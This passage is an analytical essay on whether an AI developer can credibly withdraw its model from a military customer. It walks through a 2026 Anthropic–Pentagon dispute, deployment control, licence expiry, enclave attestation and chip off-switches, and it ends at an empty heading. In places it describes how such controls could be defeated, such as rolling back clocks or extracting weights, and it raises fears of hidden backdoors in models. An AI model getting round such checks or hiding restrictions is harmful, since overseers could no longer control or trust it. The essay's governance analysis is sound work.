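# Can an AI developer credibly withdraw its model from a customer in wartime?

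## What withdrawing a model means and what makes the threat believable

Companies that develop large AI models now sell them to armed forces, which use them to sort intelligence, plan operations and write software. A developer may forbid some uses, in its contract or in a policy that users accept, and may threaten to stop supplying a customer who ignores the ban. The threat restrains the customer only if the customer believes it, and the customer has good reasons to doubt it. The model may already be running on military computers that the developer cannot reach. The developer would lose money and political goodwill by withdrawing it. A government at war might order the developer to keep supplying the model.

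The best-documented test is American. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions on what the US Department of War could do with them. (The Department of War is the name that the Department of Defense now uses; "the Pentagon" means the same body.)

### What a military customer buys

The core of the product is the model weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips, usually housed in a data centre, can run the model. The customer also needs new versions, because developers replace their models every few months, and engineers who adapt the model to the customer's data and fix what breaks. Much of the agreement that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 concerned the engineers' work. Anthropic described this work as building prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the department's own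 data and sharing technical advice. National security agencies used a special line of models called Claude Gov.

The soldier or analyst using a model usually gets it through other firms, not directly from the developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company. A prime contractor holds the main contract with the government and brings in other firms' products. A cloud provider, which for Claude was Amazon, owns the computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* traced Anthropic's early lead at the Pentagon partly to the classified data centres that Amazon had been building for the intelligence agencies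 since 2013.

The developer's terms may bind a middleman, and the developer may need the middleman's cooperation to withdraw its model. Many classified networks are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. The weights of a model copied onto such a network stay the same until the customer accepts a new version.

### Six forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal is any act by which a developer ends or reduces a customer's use of its model. From mildest to strongest:

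1. Withholding new versions. The customer keeps the model it has, which slowly falls behind. This hurts more than it may seem to. In a January memorandum the Department of War (2026) told its officials to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made that a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.
2. Declining renewal. The developer serves out its contract and signs no other. Anthropic's 2025 agreement ran for two years, so a customer in that position has time to look for a replacement.
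3. Ending support. The model still runs, but the developer's engineers stop adapting it and stop answering calls. If a change elsewhere in the system breaks something, the customer has to repair it alone.
4. Suspending access. Where users send their questions to computers that the developer or a willing cloud partner controls, that firm can refuse to answer them. It can also restore service the same day.
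5. Revoking the licence. The customer loses its legal permission to use the model. A copy on its own machines goes on working, and the developer's remedy is a lawsuit.
6. Shutting down a deployed copy. The developer stops the model from outside the customer's systems, by what the press calls a "kill switch".

The steps are ranked by how much each is meant to end, but their actual effect depends on where the model runs. Suspension can halt a cloud customer's work within minutes, while revocation, one step higher, may stop nothing on an air-gapped network. On the last step, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, swore in the California case that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running in such an environment, and the Pentagon's witness did not dispute this.

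### The dispute up to February 26, 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, in talks over a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use, and Anthropic agreed to all but those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

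In February 2026, Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Claude through Palantir in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not verify the report. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this.

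On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on defence supply, to compel service without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

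Amodei did not threaten to cut the Pentagon off, though. In the statement, he promised a smooth transition to another supplier if the department wanted one, with no disruption to military operations, and offered the models on Anthropic's terms "for as long as required". Anthropic thus showed that it would rather lose the customer than drop the two restrictions, but the statement suggests that it would not stop a model in the middle of an operation.

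### Threats that are costly to carry out

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on conflict, explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) why a threat like the developer's is hard to believe. Some threats only announce what the speaker would want to do anyway, as when a firm says it will cut its price if a competitor does. Schelling was more interested in threats to do something that would hurt both sides and that the speaker would have no reason to do once the threat had failed, such as a union's threat of a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A developer's threat to withdraw its model is mostly of this second kind. By the time the developer learns of a forbidden use, leaving would lose it revenue without undoing the use. Some developers, however, would have motives of their own to leave, such as keeping staff who dislike military work. Axios reported disquiet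 of that kind among Anthropic's engineers.

Schelling argued that the threatener must change its own incentives in advance, where the other side can see it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling concluded that contractual commitments are often weaker than they look, because everyone involved can renegotiate them.

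The other main way to make a threat believable is to stake a reputation on it. A company that has publicly said it will never permit a certain use damages its reputation if it then permits it. Schelling noted that this works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final outcome. Anthropic's reputation was fully at stake in February 2026 because anyone could see whether it signed a contract without its two restrictions. But hardly anyone can see whether a developer has tolerated a breach on a classified network, so a public pledge does much less to make a threat to withdraw over such a breach believable.

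A threat is also more believable when the developer commits to a principle instead of a quantity, because a principle leaves fewer intermediate positions to retreat to. Anthropic's two named uses have this advantage, up to a point. The senior official who spoke to Axios argued that there was much grey area around what counted as either one. Schelling saw that such arguments can be useful, because if nobody can tell whether a commitment has been kept, the party that made it can retreat without much loss.

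Customers can commit themselves too. Schelling argued that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act it is meant to prevent before anyone makes the threat, and the next best is to commit to that act. Hegseth's January order was a commitment of this kind. Once "any lawful use" was the standard clause for every supplier, an exception for Anthropic would have weakened the department's bargaining position with the other three companies. The last week of February fits Schelling's warning that two sides who bind themselves to incompatible positions end in deadlock.

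The surest commitment is to give up the choice. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compared it to an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat and has to decide whether to attack anyway. The equivalent for a model would be a copy that stops automatically under certain conditions, which no executive could be persuaded to override. A developer that has to make the decision during the war, under pressure from officials, can still back down.

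### A formula for the threat

The doubts about a withdrawal can be put in order as a chain of probabilities:

P = a × w × s

Here a is the chance that the developer is able to stop the supply, w is the chance that it is willing to if it is able, and s is the chance that the withdrawal then survives a government's attempt to override it. P is the chance that the customer loses the model. Because each step is conditional on the one before, the chances can be multiplied even if the three steps are connected. If any one of them is near zero, P is near zero too, however high the others are. For example, P is about zero for a developer that is determined to withdraw the model but has no means of reaching it.

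Let L be what the customer would lose from the withdrawal, and G what it would gain from the forbidden use. A customer that goes ahead gains G and expects to lose P × L. The threat therefore deters if

P × L > G

This comparison depends on the customer's own estimate of each quantity. A means of shutdown that the customer doesn't know about therefore has no deterrent effect, while a bluff deters as well as a real threat if the customer believes it.

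How credible a threat of withdrawal is depends on the form of withdrawal, because each form has its own values. A developer can nearly always withhold its next version, so a is close to 1, but the customer loses only the improvement. The customer would lose far more if the developer shut down a running copy, but a may be close to 0 if that copy is on an air-gapped network.

Of the three chances, w is the hardest to judge from outside. Past sacrifices are some evidence. According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which shows a willingness to lose money. But American officials approved of that cut-off, and a company that leaves the American military has to face their anger, so I would not give this evidence full weight. The chance w also depends on what the developer knows, since no developer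 leaves over a use it never hears about. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Another difficulty is that w tends to fall as L rises. Losing the model would hurt a military most when lives may depend on it, and few executives would want to cause deaths by withdrawing it. Schelling observed that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Anthropic openly admitted this limit when it promised to avoid disrupting operations. The promise also lowered L, because a customer who is sure of an orderly handover has less to fear from a departure.

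Contract rights do not affect a, because a clause cannot stop a computer. An exit right, meaning a right to suspend, terminate or decline to renew supply, affects w by making departure cheaper, since a developer that uses it owes no damages for breach. It affects s by removing the government's easiest argument for an order to continue, which is that the developer's own contract binds it to supply. A statute may still give the government another argument. In one respect, an exit right does the opposite of what Schelling recommended, because it gives the developer an additional choice when credibility comes from having fewer. The customer knows that the developer may leave, but not whether it will.

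P in the formula should be read as the extra chance of withdrawal that the forbidden use brings. The economist Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, pointed out that a threat deters only by the difference between the chance of punishment after bad behaviour and the chance after good behaviour. If the Pentagon thought that Anthropic would eventually leave in any case, it would gain nothing by obeying the restrictions. Myerson concluded that a threatener needs a reputation for restraint as well as for resolve, because an opponent who expects new demands after every concession may prefer to fight at once. This seems to have been a worry in Washington. The official who spoke to Axios complained that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications, and Amodei took care to write that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to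 limit use "in an ad hoc manner".

Estimates of L and G were also in dispute. One defence official admitted that the talks were still going only because "we need them and we need them now" (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Claude was then the only model in use on classified systems. This suggests that L was large, at least for some months. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Taken at face value, this means that G, the gain from the forbidden uses, was almost nil, and a weak threat should have been enough to deter those uses. But the department evidently valued freedom from a supplier's veto, and it was prepared to give up a good deal for it.

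### What counts as wartime

Wartime covers three legal situations: a war that Congress has declared, hostilities without a declaration, and an emergency that the President has declared. Each gives the government different powers, and so changes s. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gives the President economic powers only in time of war, and Congress last declared war in 1942. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives similar powers once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The DPA requires neither declaration, and the government used it to speed up the supply of vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

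Undeclared hostilities, by far the most common case, may add few statutory powers, but they do influence judges. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which it upheld in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict", although Congress had not declared war. A developer that expects a court to protect its withdrawal should set s lower once fighting starts, whatever the conflict is called.

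## Who can stop a model in each kind of deployment

Courts and presidents matter only if the developer can stop its model, and a in the formula is the chance that it can. That chance depends on whose machines hold the weights, and on who controls the encryption keys that unlock the file and the administrator accounts that can start or stop the computers. A developer that controls neither the keys nor the accounts can only ask somebody else to turn the model off.

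The table is ordered from the most developer control to the least. The speeds are rough estimates, except for the 180 days, which was the deadline the Pentagon set in March 2026 for removing Claude from its own systems.

| Deployment | Who holds the weights | Who holds the keys | Who can stop the model | How fast | What still runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Minutes | Nothing |
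| Commercial cloud | Usually the cloud provider | Usually the cloud provider | Provider, at the developer's request | Minutes to days | Nothing, once the provider acts |
| Government cloud region | Cloud provider, on machines reserved for agencies | Provider's screened staff | Provider or agency | Hours to weeks | The model, until one of them acts |
| Air-gapped classified network run by a contractor | Contractor or cloud provider, inside the network | The department and its contractors | The department and its contractors | No remote stop; up to 180 days for the Pentagon to remove Claude | The whole model, unchanged |
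| Device in the field | The unit that has the device | The unit | The unit | No remote stop while the device is offline | A copy on every device |
| Openly released weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Nobody needs any | Each holder, for its own copy | Never, for the developer | Every copy |

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off a customer by closing the customer's account. It can also monitor for misuse, so it can notice a breach and act on it the same day. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

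Many customers prefer to use a model through the cloud provider that already stores their data. The provider usually runs the weights on its own machines, so the developer needs the provider's cooperation to withdraw the model, and the provider has its own business with the same customer to protect. A provider that owns part of the developer may be more willing to cooperate. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, listed Amazon's cloud company and Google as the only public companies holding 10% or more of Anthropic's stock. But Amazon also runs classified data centres for the government, and it is hard to imagine it cutting off a military customer as a favour to a company it partly owns.

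A government cloud region is a set of data centres that a provider reserves for public agencies and staffs with people who have passed security checks. Claude received authorisation in June 2025 for the most sensitive unclassified work in such clouds. If the region is connected to the outside, the provider can remove a model about as fast as from a commercial cloud, although the provider may want the agency's agreement first.

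On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and their responses give some idea of how quickly a model can be cut off. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for federal agencies, immediately suspended every Anthropic model, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. In these cases the customers ended their own access, but a willing provider could presumably have done so just as quickly. The Department of War, which had Claude built into classified systems, gave itself six months to remove it.

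Some air-gapped classified networks are also clouds, meaning that a provider runs shared computers there for many users. They are still cut off from the outside, so someone with a clearance has to bring in each new version of the model, and the developer cannot send a command to the version already there.

The same is true of an edge device, which is a computer used in the field, such as a laptop in a command post or the computer on board a drone. Even a device that sometimes connects to a network is out of reach whenever its radio is jammed by the enemy or turned off by the unit. There may also be thousands of copies of the model instead of one, and the enemy may capture some of them.

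A developer that publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, has no customer to cut off. It can withhold its next model or publish it under a stricter licence. Copies already downloaded keep working, including those held by armies the developer never meant to supply.

A military can use several of these deployments at once, and the developer tends to have the least control where the stakes are highest. For example, the developer might need less than an hour to stop a model that helps clerks write memos, but have no way to stop the copy that helps draw up battle plans.

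### Anthropic's sworn account

Anthropic had to describe its own powers in unusual detail because the Pentagon had accused it of being a potential saboteur. Ramasamy, its public-sector head, swore in a declaration of March 20, 2026 that Anthropic had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model during an operation. According to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), the declaration also said that Anthropic could supply an update only if both the government and the cloud provider approved it, and that it could not see what military users typed into Claude.

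On April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them (*Order*, 2026). Anthropic answered on April 22 that a deployed model is static, meaning that it does not change or degrade by itself, and that the company could not change it without the Pentagon's knowledge. Anthropic said it also could not operate the monitoring programs that run alongside the model. It said it could influence how Claude behaved for the Pentagon only before the model went into operational use, and that the government tested every model before then.

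The California judge accepted this account as undisputed in August. Her ruling explains why even updates give Anthropic little control. Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, because any change requires Anthropic to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the department then run security tests on the replacement, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and only responds to the testers' requests.

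Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

The reasons to believe all this are fairly strong. Ramasamy was under oath, the government had months to produce contrary evidence, and the firms that would have noticed a hidden connection work for the Pentagon. Anthropic did have an interest in looking powerless, since a company that cannot reach a model can hardly sabotage it. The drawback of its argument is that Anthropic also told the Pentagon, and every other military that reads court filings, that it could not carry out a threat to shut down a classified copy. For that form of withdrawal, a is about zero. Anthropic limited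 its claim to classified systems under "existing arrangements", so it might have much more control elsewhere.

Anthropic's inability to see how its model is used matters almost as much. It could learn of a forbidden use only if the customer, a contractor or a journalist told it. In the dispute over the Maduro raid, Anthropic only asked Palantir a question, even by the government's account. The judge noted that the government had identified no step by Anthropic to stop the use of Claude, and that Amodei had assured the department, before it designated his company, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

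Anthropic can restrict how a customer uses its model even without a network connection, because it trains the model to refuse certain requests and those refusals are built into the weights. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was declining some of its prompts because the agency had the commercial model instead of a version built for government. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. It trained Claude Gov to accept classified material that the commercial model might refuse to handle. Trained refusals are a poor means of withdrawal, however, because the developer must choose them before delivery, when it does not yet know what the customer will do, and a customer that finds them in testing can reject the model.

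### The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could interfere

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, took the opposing view in a memorandum of March 2, 2026, writing that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with back doors and hidden biases. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

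Government lawyers repeated the warning in a court filing two weeks later. They argued that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" if it felt that the military was crossing its red lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a later declaration, Michael listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, including through Anthropic engineers with security clearances who work on the deployed system. Anthropic replied that only the department could give those engineers access, and that they would work under the department's supervision.

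The charge that Anthropic could switch off a running copy from outside has almost no support. Michael's memorandum described no technical means of doing so, and by August the government had backed away from the claim. The charge of drift is no more convincing, at least for a copy that stays fixed, because Anthropic cannot introduce new data into it. The engineers are a more realistic danger, as insiders are in any organisation, but the department can send them home.

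A developer might hide something in the model before handing it over, and that possibility is much harder to dismiss. In May, government lawyers told the appeals court that Claude might contain "red line" restrictions the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At a hearing in the California case, they described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not check them as it would check hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

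They had a point, because testers can try only a sample of the questions a model may face, and a model could behave well on the whole sample and badly on a rare question outside it. But this is true of every company's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether Anthropic could be trusted. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals court upheld the designation in September, holding that such risks were for the Secretary to weigh.

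A hidden restriction would not make a developer's threat believable, because it deters nobody while it stays secret, and a customer that found out about it would refuse the model. A shutdown device that both sides had agreed to could make the threat believable, but the developer would have to build it in before delivery.

The Pentagon told the court in March that it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change the installed systems on their own. This precaution shows that it thought the providers had some control over such changes. If there was any gap in Ramasamy's account, the cloud provider could close it.

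### What a developer can still withhold

A developer that cannot reach the customer's copy of its model can still withhold new versions and recall its engineers. Withholding new versions also means withholding fixes, because Claude's faults can be corrected only by training a replacement. The customer is left with a model that performs exactly as it did on the day it was installed while the conditions around it change.

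A model loses value in several ways once its developer stops supporting it. The weights contain nothing about events after training, so the model will not recognise a new weapon or commander unless its users supply documents about them. Upgrades to other programs that work with the model break their connections to it. Attackers find wordings that trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and the customer needs the developer's help to train out the weakness unless it has the access and skill to retrain the model. Meanwhile, an adversary may be using a better model.

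How fast a frozen copy falls behind depends on the work. Cyber defence is probably among the worst cases. Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic on March 3, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. The judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the middle of that month, while the White House budget office prepared rules to let other agencies do the same. Axios described agency heads scrambling to work out how to protect their systems from attacks that used Mythos. A defender with a copy of Claude frozen in early March would have been behind within five or six weeks, and might have faced attackers who had the newer model.

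One striking release does not show the normal pace, and a model that summarises intelligence reports will stay useful for much longer. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic on February 27, he ordered the company to keep serving the military for up to six months, so he evidently thought Claude would be worth having for that long. But his demand for continued service suggests he did not want to rely on a frozen copy alone. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also noted in April that the department depended on Anthropic for regular updates.

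Some simple arithmetic shows how different this is from a cut-off. Suppose that the best available model pulls ahead of the frozen copy at a steady rate, so that after t months the customer is missing g × t units of usefulness a month. If it takes T months to install a replacement from another company, the total loss is

L = g × T² / 2

If g is 1, a customer that needs three months to replace the model loses 4.5 units, and one that needs six months loses 18, so doubling the delay quadruples the loss. A customer that loses access to a hosted model loses all of the model's usefulness from the first day. If the model was worth 20 units a month, the customer would lose at least 120 units over six months.

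These numbers are only an illustration, because real progress comes in jumps and a single serious fault could make a static model unusable overnight. But the strength of the developer's threat to withhold new versions depends on how long the war lasts. Withholding them does very little harm over a few weeks and a good deal over several years, provided that the customer cannot find another supplier in the meantime.

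Customers sometimes want their model to stay the same. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that even a well-meant update can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes or the requests it will accept. They argue that a military should therefore control when it upgrades and be able to stay on a fixed version ("pinning") or return to an earlier one. They ran no experiments, but the trade-off they describe is real. Pinning protects the military from a supplier's sudden change of policy. It also gets the military used to working with an older model, which leaves the supplier with less to threaten it with.

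### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement, and Google and xAI

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the same day the government acted against Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI claimed to have better safeguards than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. The contract allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it could still protect its three red lines, which forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

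The main protection is supposed to be technical. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices, and OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack around them. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and flag or block forbidden material. OpenAI said it could update these classifiers and use them to verify independently that nobody was crossing its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, with safety researchers also involved. The company said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

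By its own account, OpenAI has much of what Anthropic swore it lacked. It can see some evidence of how the military uses its model, and it can block a class of requests while leaving the rest of the service running. Threatening to block some requests would be more believable than threatening a complete shutdown, because blocking them would do less damage to innocent uses. This power would also be close to the "operational veto" that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting, although Anthropic had no technical means of exercising one. The Pentagon may view OpenAI's powers differently.

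Whether a developer can stop a model running in a cloud depends on who may change things inside that cloud. Claude's classified deployments ran in Amazon's cloud, and the department had to approve each new Claude model. OpenAI did not explain whether the department also has to approve a new classifier, or whether OpenAI could keep its safety stack running if the department told OpenAI to leave. Cleared engineers can report a breach only if their clearances cover the work, and the government grants those clearances.

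When OpenAI announced the deal, it also had no formal contract yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, and was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the promised safety layer was "safety theater". He was an angry competitor writing within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, but his scepticism is reasonable until someone outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can describe how the layer works.

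OpenAI also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons need a model on board. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after the enemy has jammed its radio, but less so for a system in which a model in a data centre picks the targets and sends them to a weapon over a working link. The cloud-only rule would not prevent that use, so OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and the wording of the contract.

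OpenAI and the department amended the agreement on March 2 to forbid the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. For a developer that wants to be able to withdraw, excluding an agency is more useful than banning surveillance, because OpenAI can simply not deploy there. A ban on intentional surveillance is hard to enforce with a classifier, because a request to match a list of names against location records may look the same whether the people listed are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

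Google and xAI are under the same pressure to accept every lawful use as Anthropic was. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he had many other vendors, that they had never raised the same concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the department. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. If Google or xAI accepted those terms, it could claim more credibly than Anthropic could that it was able to stop its model.

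Google has a further advantage, in principle, because it sells cloud services directly to the government. Where its models run in its own cloud, it can turn them off without another company's consent. xAI would need that consent wherever another company hosts its models. But on an air-gapped network, even Google's engineers could reach the machines only while the department let them in.

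## Building a means of revocation into a model the customer hosts

A developer that cannot send commands into a classified network can still deliver a copy of its model that stops working unless the developer renews its licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concluded that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner of a machine controls what information reaches it. The owner can block any signal to stop, but cannot forge a signal to continue if that signal must carry the developer's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

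With expiry, the developer's executives also no longer need to order a shutdown in the middle of a war, because the model will stop if they do nothing. This probably raises w, the chance that they are willing to withdraw, but not by much. They would still know that doing nothing would stop the model, and they could give in at any moment by signing the next licence, whereas burning the bridge in Schelling's example removes the option to retreat.

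### Licence files and check-ins

The simplest means of revocation is a licence file that the developer signs and delivers with the weights. It lists the model, the machines that may run it and an expiry date. The program that loads the weights checks the file whenever the model starts and at intervals afterwards, and shuts the model down once the date has passed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes protections for chip licences that would also suit a file. The signature stops the customer from writing its own licence, a serial number stops it from reusing an old one, and a device number stops it from using one licence on many machines.

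A licence file can be renewed across an air gap, because someone with a clearance can carry in the next one on a disk. The clock is a bigger problem, since the expiry date works only if the machine keeps the correct time, and the owner of an ordinary computer can change its clock. Physical possession is a bigger problem still, because the licence restricts only the loading program, while the weights are stored on the customer's disk in usable form. With good engineers and enough time, the owner can eventually run them without that program.

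With a periodic check-in, the customer's machine contacts a licence server that the developer runs and receives permission to run the model for the next few days. The developer can then refuse to renew permission soon after it learns of a breach, and the machine has to measure only a short interval by its own clock. But a check-in normally needs a connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international pause on AI development, would allow people to handle the requests instead. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry in a new licence file each time. The check-in is no more secure against a customer who has time to tamper with the machine, because the customer still has usable weights and the program that does the checking.

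Either method would work on a customer that intends to obey the law but might otherwise keep using the model after its contract ends. Such a customer would have to act deliberately to keep the model running, and could hardly claim afterwards that it had misunderstood. A defence ministry that had decided to keep the model could defeat both methods.

### Weights that only approved hardware can unlock

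The developer can avoid leaving usable weights on the customer's disk by encrypting them and releasing the key only to a chip that proves what software it is running. This relies on confidential computing, in which a processor sets aside a sealed area, called an enclave, that the rest of the machine cannot read. The proof is called remote attestation. *Amulet* (2025), a design for protecting models on users' devices, uses roughly these steps:

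1. The customer's machine starts an enclave. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it in a way that the developer can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The developer's server checks that the chip is genuine and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
3. The customer copies the encrypted weights onto the machine.
4. The enclave receives the key through a channel that nothing else on the machine can read.
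5. The enclave decrypts the weights. The customer can send prompts and get answers without ever holding readable weights.

The protection on AI chips has improved quickly. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that it did not yet cover a model spread over several chips, as the largest models are. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from such protection at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and near zero for one with 70 billion.

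The developer can take back a key released this way only if the approved software erases it after a set period and requests another. Attestation can prove that the customer is running such software. The approved software can also ensure that the model runs only alongside a program that blocks forbidden requests. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. It might give a developer some of the control that OpenAI claims over its cloud models, even on machines that the developer cannot reach.

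Google Cloud offers Gemini models for air-gapped machines on customers' premises, with confidential computing. According to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, the full weights can go on hardware that Google does not own, and the model is erased when the machine loses power. This protects Google against theft. Google could use it to withdraw the model only if restarting the model required a new key from Google.

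On an air-gapped network, someone has to carry the chip's proof out and the key back in at every renewal. The customer could avoid these trips by keeping a key server inside the network, but it would then physically control the server as well as the chip. The expiry still needs a trustworthy clock, and O'Gara and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how to secure one against an owner who wants it to run slow.

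The main weakness remains the customer's physical possession of the hardware. Cloud companies use enclaves to assure customers that their data cannot be read by the company. O'Gara and colleagues warn that today's enclaves are not physically secure enough to withstand an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that makers of these systems generally do not aim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. The chip has to be able to use the weights while the model runs, and a state has laboratories, time and spare machines to study. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the ten most important projects in AI security, which suggests that no good one is on sale yet.

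### Chips that need renewed authorisation

A lock on the chip would work whatever software the customer used. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits throughout each AI chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks some essential part of the chip's work. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

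This design counts operations instead of days, so it needs no clock. But if a military works a chip twice as hard during an offensive, the chip's allowance runs out in half the time. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the military would need new licences after every power cut. For sites without a connection, Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the licences in by hand.

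To unlock such a chip, its owner would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with perhaps a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal. Ansari thinks a state could defeat the protection on individual chips but could not afford to repeat the work on thousands.

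This is reassuring for a government that wants to control chips, but much less so for a developer that wants to control a model. Once a state gets readable weights out of one machine, it can run copies on any chips without the lock. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, as in international nuclear inspections. But a military is unlikely to let a supplier's inspectors into a classified data centre during a dispute.

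No developer can use these chips yet. Ansari considers hardware off-switches plausible but says they have no working prototypes, and cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

### A 30-day licence

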